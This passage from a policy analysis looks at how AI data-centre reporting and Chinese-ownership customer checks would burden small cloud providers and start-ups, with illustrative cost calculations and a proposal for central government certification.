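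There are still many smaller cloud companies. In Nvidia's latest quarter, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products, and smaller clouds and AI developers bought $47.5 billion, or 44% of the total. These figures exclude Google's own chips, so they understate the hyperscalers' dominance. In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, a blog post, the investor Tunguz (2026) writes that the smaller buyers rely on financial support from Nvidia, which has been tightening its terms. For a new cloud company, losing that support could be a bigger obstacle than filling in a reporting form.

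### A newcomer that rents

Cluster reporting would add very little to the costs of a start-up that rents its chips. Suppose reporting costs a cloud provider $1 million a year and it rents out 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each. It could recover this by charging an extra $10 a year per chip, on top of $17,520 in rent. A provider with only 1,000 chips would have to charge an extra $1,000 per chip, or almost 6%, and might lose its customers. A high reporting threshold avoids this by exempting small providers.

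Customer checks are riskier for a start-up. The November rule requires data centres to look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, which takes longer when a customer has many investors. A cautious provider would turn a customer away if:

expected profit < cost of the check + (chance of a violation × cost of a violation)

Suppose, for illustration, that checking a customer costs the provider $5,000, the chance of a hidden Chinese parent company is one in 1,000, and a violation would cost $50 million. The expected cost of accepting the customer is then $55,000. The provider would reject a start-up that would bring in $20,000 in profit and accept a large company that would bring in $5 million, even if both were equally likely to have a hidden Chinese parent. For a start-up with a few well-known American investors, the risk would be close to zero, so the burden would fall mainly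 on small companies with foreign or complicated ownership.

Operators could find it simpler to avoid Chinese customers than to track how close they are to the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. A large provider can set aside a whole building for those customers, but a company with one data centre cannot.

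The provider doing the checking may also compete with the customer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are almost certainly the three largest AI cloud companies, and all three develop their own large models. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. A start-up that has to disclose its owners and plans to one of them may be giving information to a rival, which could also use the check as an excuse to delay the start-up.

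So far, these companies seem to care more about rental income than about holding back competitors. SpaceX rents computing power to both Anthropic and Google, although its own AI division competes with them. But Anthropic and Google are huge customers with other suppliers, so their experience is weak evidence of how a provider would treat a small start-up with no other supplier.

The select agent programme avoids this conflict because the FBI checks new staff, and one check can cover several organisations. A government office could check AI companies in the same way and issue a certificate that every cloud provider had to accept. A start-up would then pay for one check instead of one at each provider, and would not have to show its list of investors to a competitor. It might still have to wait for the certificate.
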